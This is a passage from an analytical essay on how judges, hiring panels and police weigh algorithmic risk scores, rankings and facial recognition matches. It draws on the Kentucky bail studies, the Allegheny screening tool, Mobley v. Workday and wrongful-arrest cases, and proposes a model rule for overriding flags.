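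The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase may have come from judges who were hearing the prediction for the first time. To estimate how many there were, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that line made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points afterwards, which suggests that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the rest, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone had an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, a 30% to 40% increase in lenient bail for marginal cases. This range reflects the correction but not sampling error, which is a concern because the data include less than three months from before the law.

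As a further check, Albright looked at people accused of misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from a "low risk" label, but the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that following a recommendation reduces a judge's liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, people may blame the judge, but a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature that made it. In *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, McKay (2025) adds that only mistaken releases are visible, because nobody can tell whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved well. In the numerical example, protection from blame for following a flag has the same effect as blame for rejecting it. If an error made by following the flag carries a loss of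 5 units instead of 10, and an error made by rejecting it still carries a loss of 10, the threshold is again 0.67.

The results fit this explanation, but Albright did not measure blame, and some judges may simply have been obeying the law. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a court "shall order" the release of a defendant who poses a low risk, and moderate-risk defendants get similar treatment, though judges kept the power to decide who posed a low risk.

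Others may have wanted to avoid giving a reason, although the duty was light. Albright reports that a judge could override the recommendation by saying something like "flight risk" to the officer on the phone. The statute requires written reasons for a different decision, refusing to release someone who has earned enough credit toward bail by spending days in jail. Another section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011), created by the same act, requires written reasons for refusing release in certain drug cases. A bill drafted for the Kentucky Legislature (2015) proposed a much heavier requirement, written findings with "reasons specific to the defendant". Because the recommendation and the duty to give a spoken reason were introduced together, Albright's study cannot isolate the effect of requiring a reason.

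Most judges still disagreed with most recommendations. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to 37% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The Intercept (2020), citing Stevenson's research, reports that more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by early 2016, well after Albright's data end. A recommendation can evidently change decisions in close cases without determining the rest.

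In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk assessment in the courts and find that algorithmic advice has had modest effects at most on judges' decisions. They also find that judges often override the advice and show no clear sign of over-relying on it. In the first randomized trial in a real court, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not receive them. An institution should therefore find out whether its members depart from the flag too rarely or too often before it makes departing harder or easier.

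### Whether overrides improve decisions

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the best case for discouraging overrides. It studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who received a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The law allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear or be arrested again, so their decisions had a fairly clear measure of success.

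A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply by releasing more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. They also had to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved if released, and for this they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom released many more people than others.

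Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The paper cites a similar result for managers who made exceptions to hiring tests.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, which counts against a ban on overrides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the sample as 62 judges, so this group is only about six people. They had similar experience to their colleagues and overrode about as often, in similar cases, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to have been how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing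 a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

Counting overrides would not have distinguished the two groups. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy is right for everyone, because a policy's effect depends on the decision-makers' skill.

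The argument against discouraging overrides comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of call workers at the Allegheny hotline who decided which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county's tool gave each report a score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was in the top range, the tool labeled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

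After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had been giving the tool wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real records. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were badly wrong. This let the researchers compare the scores workers saw with the correct ones in a real service, where planting errors deliberately would have been unethical.

The workers caught many of the scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underrated reports they received, but for only 15% of the others. The workers had apparently recognized a real risk that the score missed.

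Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated overrated reports noticeably less often only in the highest range. They investigated 66% of all reports labeled mandatory and 57% of those that should not have had the label. Some of the latter investigations may have been justified, since a report just below the cut-off may still deserve one. But the gap suggests that workers corrected omission errors better than commission errors. The approval rule can't fully explain this, because workers also failed to correct inflated scores in the middle range, where they needed no approval. The difference may partly reflect the readiness to act that Skitka found in the engine and reactor scenarios.

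The two studies examined different kinds of disagreement. The Allegheny workers could hear the call and look up the correct records, so they could detect errors in the tool's input data. Most had also learned the job before the tool was introduced. The judges were usually disputing the predictions of an algorithm that worked as intended, and they had few ways to learn that their own predictions were worse. An override is therefore most likely to help when committee members can identify something the algorithm lacked or had wrong. The override may still be a mistake, since the weaker judges also had extra information and misused it.

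### What written reasons can do

Tao and colleagues directly tested a requirement to give reasons. In a university data science class, students wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from a language model, four of them deliberately bad. One bad suggestion, for example, brought in an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Some students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others, chosen at random, also had to justify each choice in writing. The comparison covered 129 students.

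| | No reasons required | Reasons required for every choice |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions adopted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions adopted | 81% | 86% |

Students who gave reasons resisted more of the bad advice without rejecting more of the good. They had to write whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so the rule made neither choice easier than the other, and nobody faced blame for going against the AI. The improvement therefore probably came from students judging the suggestions better. Requiring reasons only for rejections would have made rejecting take more effort than accepting, but the experiment did not test that rule.

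The result may not carry over to committees, because the students were individuals revising their own work with little at stake. They also still adopted two in five of the flawed suggestions. Tao and colleagues knew of only one earlier educational study that required students to justify such choices, and it combined the requirement with other teaching. In the chatbot experiment described earlier, an alert that required a written reply was not reliably better than no warning. The results may differ because people in that experiment were replying to a warning, while the students had to defend each choice.

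Written reasons are less useful for showing how much the flag influenced a decision. Many of the students' justifications were superficial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors in setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In American trademark cases, courts claimed to apply tests with up to thirteen factors, but two of the factors seemed to decide the outcome. These people may all have believed the reasons they gave. A misconduct panel could likewise write two paragraphs about a student's inconsistent style without realizing that nobody would have noticed it without the detector's flag.

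The bail judges' survey answers broadly matched their decisions, so stated reasons have some value as evidence, but they mainly show which considerations people are willing to defend. A committee can make its reasons more informative by crossing out every mention of the flag and asking whether what remains would still support the decision.

### Accountability for the process and for the outcome

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, but Romeo and Conti found no good evidence that accountability helps. Accountability can mean at least two things, which may explain part of the disagreement. People may have to answer for whether the decision turned out well (outcome accountability) or for how they reached it (process accountability), for instance whether they read the student's drafts and considered other explanations.

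Outcome accountability is uneven when only one kind of error comes to light. Bail judges hear about the people they released who went on to commit crimes, so they risk blame for rejecting a recommendation to detain, while a recommendation to release gives them a defense. A misconduct panel can face pressure toward leniency instead, because a wrongly punished student may appeal but a wrongly cleared one will not. An institution should therefore work out which of its errors come to light before it writes an override rule.

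Process accountability can bring the threshold back toward 0.50, since members who did the work have less to fear from a bad result. This holds only if reviewers treat decisions to follow the flag and decisions to override it alike. An audit that examines only overrides has the same effect as requiring reasons only for overrides, even if the auditors are fair and never look at outcomes.

### A model rule

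An institution could adopt the following rule and adapt it to its own standard of proof:

1. The committee decides on all the evidence and does not presume that the flag is right.
2. It gives brief written reasons for every decision, whether or not it agrees with the flag.
3. If it upholds the flag, the reasons identify the other evidence that supports the decision. If there is none, they state how often such flags are right and why that is enough.
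4. If it overrides the flag, the reasons identify information that the algorithm lacked or had wrong, or explain why the flag and the other evidence together fall short of the standard of proof.
5. An override needs no special approval. If a decision could do serious harm, a second person checks it, whichever way it goes.
6. A reviewer reads a random sample of decisions of both kinds, without knowing how they turned out, and assesses whether the committee examined the evidence.

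The second half of clause 4 covers weak flags. A committee should not need new information to reject a flag that is right only 45% of the time, because such a flag does not prove the case. Applying the first half requires knowing which inputs the algorithm used, so the institution should ask the vendor for a list of them before the rule takes effect.

None of the studies above tested this combination, and it has several weaknesses. A committee that upholds 90 flags in 100 would write 100 sets of reasons instead of ten, and the 90 could soon become copies of one another. A paragraph that a reviewer could move from one student's file to another's without anyone noticing does not give a reason for either decision. A limit of about 75 words, as in the Australian logs, would reduce the work but might make the copying worse.

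The institution also controls only some of the blame. A reviewer may accept that a hiring panel or a police team acted carefully, but a newspaper, a court or an angry family can still ask why they ignored the flag. The institution can reduce this pressure by issuing decisions in the committee's name and defending careful ones that turn out badly. Members will trust it to defend them once they have seen it do so.

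Clause 5 lets poor decision-makers keep making poor overrides, as most of the bail judges did. If an institution can establish the truth in enough cases, it should compare its overrides with the flags they replaced and restrict overrides if the flags do better. Many committees will never have such data. Letting them override freely assumes that their members usually have relevant information that the software lacks, and an institution should be able to say what that information is.

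Finally, members write their reasons after voting, when they have an incentive to make the decision look inevitable. The secretary can attach the provisional decisions that members recorded before seeing the flag. If four of five members would have cleared the student, and the final reasons mention no evidence they didn't already have, a reviewer can see that the flag may have swayed them, which the reasons alone would not show.

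## Hiring panels that start from a score or ranking

A rule about overrides protects only the people whose cases reach the committee, and most job applications never do. Software scores or ranks the applications, a recruiter or panel reads those near the top, and the panel interviews a few of the applicants. The panel can correct a high score given to a weak applicant, because members will read the application and may meet the person, but they can't correct a low score on an application that nobody opens.

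### Where each error arises

A typical tool, described in a court order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (discussed below), extracts skills from the job posting and the application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Such a rating can be wrong for reasons that no panel would guess. For example, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference that has nothing to do with the candidate's quality.

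In a hypothetical case, 400 people apply for ten posts, and 40 of them would do the job well. Software ranks all the applicants, and the panel reads the top 40 applications.

| Stage | Strong applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 40 | 360 |
| In the top 40 of the ranking | 20 | 20 |
| Shortlisted after the panel reads the 40 applications | 16 | 4 |
| Hired after interviews | 9 | 1 |

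The ranking is useful, since its top 40 include 20 strong applicants and 40 applications drawn at random would include only four. The other 20 in the top 40 are weaker, but the panel can notice them on paper and again in person, and by the end only one of these weaker applicants is left. The ranking also leaves out 20 strong applicants, and the panel has no chance to find any of them, however carefully it works.

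The panel also wrongly drops four strong applicants at the reading stage, but a reviewer could find these mistakes because members read the files and presumably recorded their reasons. Most of its decisions not to hire the seven other strong applicants it interviewed were not errors, because there were only ten posts.

This looks like a success to the employer, since nine out of ten hires are good. The employer loses very little by missing the 20 people, because it filled its posts without them. Those people bear nearly all the loss, and they receive only a rejection or no reply. An employer therefore has little reason of its own to look for omission errors, unless good applicants are scarce or the errors fall on one group.

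The strong applicants a ranking screens out can come mostly from one group, even if the panel treats everyone equally. Suppose there are 40 strong applicants, half of them over the age of 40, and the ranking lets through 14 of the younger ones and six of the older ones. If the panel then treats both groups alike, about 70% of its strong hires will be younger, but a review of only the panel's decisions would find nothing wrong.

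*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organizations that used AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. That review could mean reading every application, or it could mean looking at a ranked list and rejecting everyone below a line, in which case the score determines the outcome in 360 of the 400 cases.

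### When the recommendations are biased

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), the study behind that press release, tested what human review adds when the software favors one race. It used data from 528 Americans recruited online. Each person had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, signalled race.

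Each person did this four times, first without AI and then with three sets of simulated recommendations. People had to choose three candidates, and the researchers discarded trials in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, so every remaining shortlist had two candidates from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated share of shortlists with two white candidates.

| AI's recommendations | Jobs paying $110,000–135,000 | Jobs paying $30,000–35,000 |
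|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

People showed no significant preference without AI or with balanced recommendations. With moderately biased recommendations, which mostly copied the bias of real language models, their choices matched the AI's closely, with no statistically detectable difference. They resisted a little only when the AI recommended one group exclusively.

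The 90% figure implies that each white candidate had about a 95% chance of reaching the interview and each of the others about 55%, because two places went to one group and one to the other. This is a large gap between people with equal qualifications, but the figure does not mean that 90% of the people chosen were white.

The design probably exaggerates how much people defer to AI in general. Four equally good candidates competed for three places, so following the AI did not lower the quality of the selection, and a participant in a hurry had no better way to choose. The results show how a bias gets through when candidates are close, not that people would pass over a clearly better one. Participants also did not always pay close attention, and chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of trials. But real shortlists are also full of near-ties, and recruiters read quickly too.

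Hiring experience did not predict who resisted the bias, and a low opinion of the AI did not reliably protect against it. Among people who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant to them, a bias that fitted a stereotype, such as favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs, moved decisions by only 4% on average. An equally strong bias against the stereotype moved them by 49%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people are better at spotting a bias they expect. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before the task seemed to make choices about 13% less stereotyped, but none of the specific comparisons was statistically significant.

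### Whether recruiters undo a fair algorithm

If biased software makes recruiters biased, fair software might correct this, as long as they don't override it to suit their own preferences. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking.

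The applicants were real people who had earlier done a task for money. In the hiring version, the task was to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Each recruiter saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score, and chose one from each pair. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums. The bankers made similar choices about whom to trust with a loan.

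A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both, favoring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told people which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

People followed the two systems equally, so the warning seems to have made no difference. They did not follow either closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, but that comparison overstates the software's accuracy because it had learned from the same pool of applicants it was rating.

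This weak influence still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favored women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic AI, it turned into a preference for men. The preference for Germans remained with the fair AI. Human discrimination therefore cancelled only part of the benefit of a fair algorithm.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and that they overrode the fair AI to favor the applicants they preferred. Their own results support the first claim better than the second. People who had said they preferred men or Germans did choose them more often, but to the same extent with either AI or none. The fair AI did not make people's preferences any stronger or weaker. It added a second influence beside them. (The selective adherence described earlier would have shown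 up as a stronger effect of preferences when people had an AI that agreed with them.)

The gap between 55% here and near-perfect imitation in the résumé study is smaller than it looks. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in several ways that mattered to them, and they had just written down how much each one mattered. The Americans in the résumé study were choosing between evenly matched candidates. A hiring panel will meet both situations, and it should expect the ranking to matter most among the candidates it finds hardest to separate.

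In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether its decisions or their own had been right. Participants put their employer's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted.

### Recommendations that leave room for the panel

Most recommendation software is designed to be right as often as possible on its own. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tests whether this is the best aim when a person makes the final decision. In its online game, 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants, and could earn a bonus for correct decisions. Players saw which role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of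 those in sales and 40% of those in communications. Either piece of information, used perfectly, would give the right answer 76% of the time.

| Recommendations | Right decisions | Decisions against a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Best guess about every applicant | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Best guess, given only when fairly safe | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Best guess about sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% | 25.6% |
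| The last two combined | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The standard design, in the second row, raised people's accuracy only to the algorithm's own level. The most successful design left engineers out of the calculation behind its recommendations, on the assumption that players would hire them anyway. It therefore sometimes recommended rejecting a good engineer, and players mostly knew to overrule it. Of the four groups that received recommendations, the one that followed them most closely made the fewest right decisions, so a low override rate is a poor indicator of quality.

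People still fell well short of what was possible. A player who used the combined design perfectly would have made one mistake in 25 decisions. Of the 961 people who had recommendations, 376 gave a wrong answer to at least one question about how the recommendations worked, and the benefits were clearer among the rest.

The game had no résumés, and its players, unlike an employer, could see a chart of exactly which applicants were good. To build software that focuses on its panel's weak spots, an employer would need to know where the panel goes wrong, and it can't learn that about applicants it never hired. The more modest practical lesson is that a panel that is good at judging technical skill from a work sample gains little from a score for technical skill, and should ask for help with whatever it judges badly.

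### Managers who made exceptions to a job test

Players in the game improved on the algorithm by overruling it, but the best-known evidence from real workplaces suggests that overruling makes decisions worse. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2017), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired someone with a worse rating while someone with a better one was available.

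People hired after the test arrived stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Green applicants who were passed over and then hired in a later month tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them. If managers had mostly been using good private information, the applicants they made exceptions for should have stayed longer.

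The main outcome was how long a person stayed in the job. This matters in high-turnover work, where each departure means recruiting and training a replacement, but it is only one part of being a good hire. For some firms the researchers also had data on output per hour, and they found no sign that people hired as exceptions made up for their short stays by working faster. They could not measure how much people helped colleagues or whether they would have done well in a different role. Length of stay also does not show whether the test was fair, since people may leave early because of a long commute, illness or bad treatment.

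Length of stay is known only for people who got the job. The data include the passed-over greens, whom a manager had turned down, only because the firm later hired them. Nobody knows how long the rejected reds would have stayed. The study is therefore good evidence that, in jobs of this kind, managers shouldn't make exceptions for people the test rated lower, but it can't show how many good workers the test kept out.

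In terms of the override threshold from the previous section, these managers overrode too readily. This would also have been hard to notice at the time, because any single exception can look sensible.

### A law that depends on how much the score counts

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is one of the few laws whose application depends on how much weight people give an algorithm's output. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, gives the penalty as up to $1,500 per violation per day.

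The law covers a tool only if its score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly, as any of three situations:

- the employer relies on the output alone
- the output is one of several criteria and carries more weight than any other
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that rests on other factors, including human judgement.

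The second situation is almost the definition of a dominant input. Regulating it is sensible, but it is hard to observe. The law doesn't cover an employer that describes the score as one of four equal criteria, and nobody has to test whether that description is true. It might be far off, since some participants in the résumé study who called the recommendations unimportant followed them anyway.

Whether the definition applies also depends on the stage of hiring. The score may well be one factor among many when the panel in the example discusses its 40 applications, but it was the only factor for the 360 people below the line. An employer that considers only the panel's discussion could sincerely conclude that the law doesn't cover it.

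Many employers seem to have decided that the law does not cover them, though it is impossible to tell how many were right. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not call the other employers violators, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and does not have to publish that decision.

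A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. Enforcement that relies on complaints is weak here anyway, because people excluded by a ranking seldom know there was one.

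### *Mobley v. Workday* in late 2026

The same difficulty arises in the most important American lawsuit over automated screening. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruiting software, in 2023. He claims disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Workday was not the employer. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Mobley wants to hold it liable as an "agent" of the employers, and the court let the claims proceed in July 2024.

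In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for people aged 40 and over to join the age claim. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday had told the court that about 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its system in the period. That number includes rejections by people as well as any by software.

Workday lost two more rulings in the summer of 2026. On June 22, Judge Rita Lin let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software can screen out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. Workday says its tools consider only qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

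On November 10 Workday asked the court to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class status for the other claims. A hearing on both requests is due on March 9, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that courts examine group claims much more closely at this second stage. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

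Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's arguments. The company says that recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject, so responsibility would have to be judged job by job. It also says that for most of the 15,000 applicants, there is "no evidence" that the software scored them. Finally, it argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

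The last of these arguments is weaker than it seems. Most applicants are rejected under any method, as 390 of 400 would be in the example above, but a biased ranking changes which ones, and each rejection looks the same from outside. The argument about missing evidence is stronger, since applicants who go to court must prove that software they never saw affected them. An employer could settle the question for its own applicants by recording each score, the cut-off and whether anyone opened the file.

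A loss for Workday may not shift the blame from panels to the vendor. A Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to Mills.

### What a panel can do

A panel can find strong applicants whom the ranking missed only by reading applications below the cutoff. In the example, the secretary could draw 36 of the 360 low-ranked applications at random and mix them, unmarked, with the top 40. On average, two of the 36 will come from strong applicants, though the chance that none will is about one in nine.

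If members judge these applications as well as they judged the others, they will pick four-fifths of the strong ones and one-fifth of the rest. That is about eight people, only one or two of them strong. If the ranking had missed nobody, members would still have picked about seven. The panel can therefore learn almost nothing about the ranking from the number picked on paper. To learn more, it has to interview these people in the same way as everyone else. Even then, it should combine the results of many rounds and check whether the strong applicants it finds have something in common, such as a career break or a foreign degree.

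Eight extra interviews are expensive, and a panel filling one post may manage only one or two, but it can pool its results with other panels that use the same software. An extra interview can only help a low-ranked applicant, whereas a student drawn into a misconduct review can be harmed. Recruiters can also look for candidates themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes recruiters who check an AI's recommended candidates and then add others by searching a database that has no AI ranking. The recruiter's own habits affect who turns up in such a search, so it can't replace a random sample.

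The other measure, as described earlier, is for members to hand in their interview scores before anyone sees the ranking. They should agree on the questions and the scale before the interviews. They will know that most interviewees ranked fairly high, but not in what order.

Once panel members have read the résumé and met the applicant, a tool that matches résumés to job postings usually adds nothing, so the panel could reasonably leave the tool's ranking sealed.

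Panels have more reason to give weight to software that gathers new information. In *Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025), finalists chosen with reports from AI-run interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. The advantage may be largest for early-career technical jobs, where résumés reveal little. The pass rate covers only candidates who reached the final interview, just as length of stay in the job-test study covers only people who were hired.

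The earlier advice against using the flag as a tiebreaker matters especially here, because people in the résumé study copied the AI's bias when choosing between equal candidates. Members could separate tied finalists by marking a short work sample with the candidates' names removed.

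## Police decisions that start from a match or risk score

Police officers seldom discuss a flag together in one room, as a hiring panel can with its ranking. The flag passes from an analyst to a detective, then to a supervisor, a prosecutor and perhaps a judge, and each of them may take the previous step as confirmation that the flag is right. A meeting has the same weakness when members speak in turn and each defers to those who spoke before.

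Suppose four people review a match one after another, and each signs the file if they approve it. If each reviewer independently catches half of the wrong matches, about 6% get past all four. If the first catches half, but the other three mostly trust the earlier reviews and each catch one in ten of the wrong matches that reach them, about 36% get through with the same four signatures on file.

### From a photograph to an arrest

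A facial recognition case often goes through five steps:

1. An investigator chooses a probe image, such as a frame from security footage.
2. Software compares it with a database of photographs and lists the people whose faces look most similar.
3. An analyst picks one of these candidates, or none.
4. A detective puts the candidate's photograph in a line-up with several "fillers", people who are not suspects, and shows it to a witness.
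5. If the witness picks the candidate, the detective applies for an arrest warrant.

The size of the database largely determines how many lookalikes turn up at step 2. If the software wrongly matches two people once in a million comparisons, a search of ten million photographs will return about ten innocent people, whether or not the culprit is in the database. A search of 100 million will return about 100. These are the people who look most like the culprit, so they are the hardest to rule out by eye.

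Suppose that in 100 searches of the smaller database, the culprit's photograph is there in 50, and the software lists it in 45. The analyst picks the culprit in 30 searches, picks a lookalike in 40, and reports no match in the other 30. The detective receives 70 names, and 43% of them are right.

The line-up should separate the culprits from the lookalikes. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when the culprit is present, and picks someone 60% of the time when the culprit is absent. In a fair line-up of six, an innocent candidate looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so the witness picks that person 10% of the time when the culprit is absent. But the software chose this candidate because they resemble the culprit, so the witness might pick them 45% of the time.

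| | Culprits | Innocent people | Share who are culprits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the detective receives | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| Witness picks them from a fair line-up | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Witness picks them when the candidate is the best likeness | 18 | 18 | 50% |

The figures are invented, but they show why the witness's choice can add little. The software and the witness have both responded to the same resemblance, so treating them as separate evidence counts that resemblance twice. The ACLU of Minnesota makes the same objection to line-ups that combine one facial recognition result with five fillers. Fillers who resemble the probe image as closely would make the line-up fairer, but also make the culprit harder to pick out. Fingerprints or phone records are better evidence because they don't depend on what anyone looks like.

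### The case of Kimberlee Williams

In December 2019 and January 2020, someone posed as account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. The bank's investigator sent an image of the suspect to Crimedex, a national mailing list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a facial recognition search and sent back the name and photograph of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland.

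Yu and Wessler describe what happened next in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. They work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has taken up Williams's case, so this is her side's account. The investigator told police in Montgomery County that the name came from facial recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County investigation. This made a computer's match look like a human identification backed by another police force, although nobody had found any new evidence.

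The detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked alike. They did not check whether Williams could have been in Maryland, though her social media posts carried Oklahoma location tags. They did not investigate a name, unconnected with the accounts, that appeared on a fraudulent check. They did not tell the court about the facial recognition search when they applied for a warrant. In June 2021, security staff at a military base in Oklahoma found the warrants during a routine identity check. Williams spent six months in jail before the last charges were dropped.

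Detectives in each county could have stopped the error by asking where she lived. The later detectives knew less than the first about where the name came from, but they appeared to have more reason to believe it.

### What the known cases have in common

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports 15 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine as of March. Both figures are minimums, because people can be counted only if they find out that police used facial recognition, and the papers behind Williams's warrants did not mention it. The counts show that the same failure keeps happening, but they cannot give an error rate without the number of searches.

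Many of the arrests were clear commission errors, because police could already see evidence against the match. Yu and Wessler report that Michael Oliver had sleeves of tattoos that the suspect lacked, and that Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the suspect in the footage was not pregnant. In Nijeer Parks's case, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. For at least seven of the 14 people on Yu and Wessler's list, the match had contaminated the line-ups.

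Sometimes the contrary evidence is in the file but never reaches the next reviewer. Robert Dillon is suing police in Florida over an arrest in 2024. The ACLU of Florida, which represents him, says the warrant application left out that the suspect was a "regular" at a restaurant five hours from Dillon's home, and that a search of license plate records had found no sign of Dillon's car nearby. If so, the judge could not have corrected the error, however carefully they read the application.

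Campaigners and the industry disagree about how much of this is the software's fault. Most of the people on the list are Black, and Yu and Wessler cite studies that found higher false match rates for people of color, women, and younger and older people. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* puts more blame on police procedure and reports that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups. Better software would return fewer lookalikes, but the few that remained would look more like the suspect, and detectives would probably trust them more.

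### How well reviewers compare faces

A human check on a match works only if the person checking is good at telling faces apart. David Dobolyi and colleagues studied this skill in a February 2026 paper. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), nearly 4,000 people took a standard face recognition test, and their scores varied widely. The researchers also compared people's judgements of facial similarity with those of six commercial and open-source systems. People with high test scores were much more likely to agree with the algorithms. Agreement sometimes differed between Black and white faces, but not in the same way for every system.

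Dobolyi concludes that an average reviewer may be no better than the software, and that institutions should measure how good their reviewers are. This is sensible advice, because a police force that tests its software but not its analysts doesn't know how reliable the whole process is.

However, the study measured agreement about similarity, not the ability to catch a wrong match. It did not test whether a reviewer who knows the software's answer can still reject it, or what happens when a detective and a witness follow the reviewer. If a force recruits the best recognizers and their judgments closely resemble the software's, the same lookalikes may fool them. The force should test its analysts on wrong candidates from real searches as well as on ordinary pairs of faces.

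### VioGén and the risk of another attack

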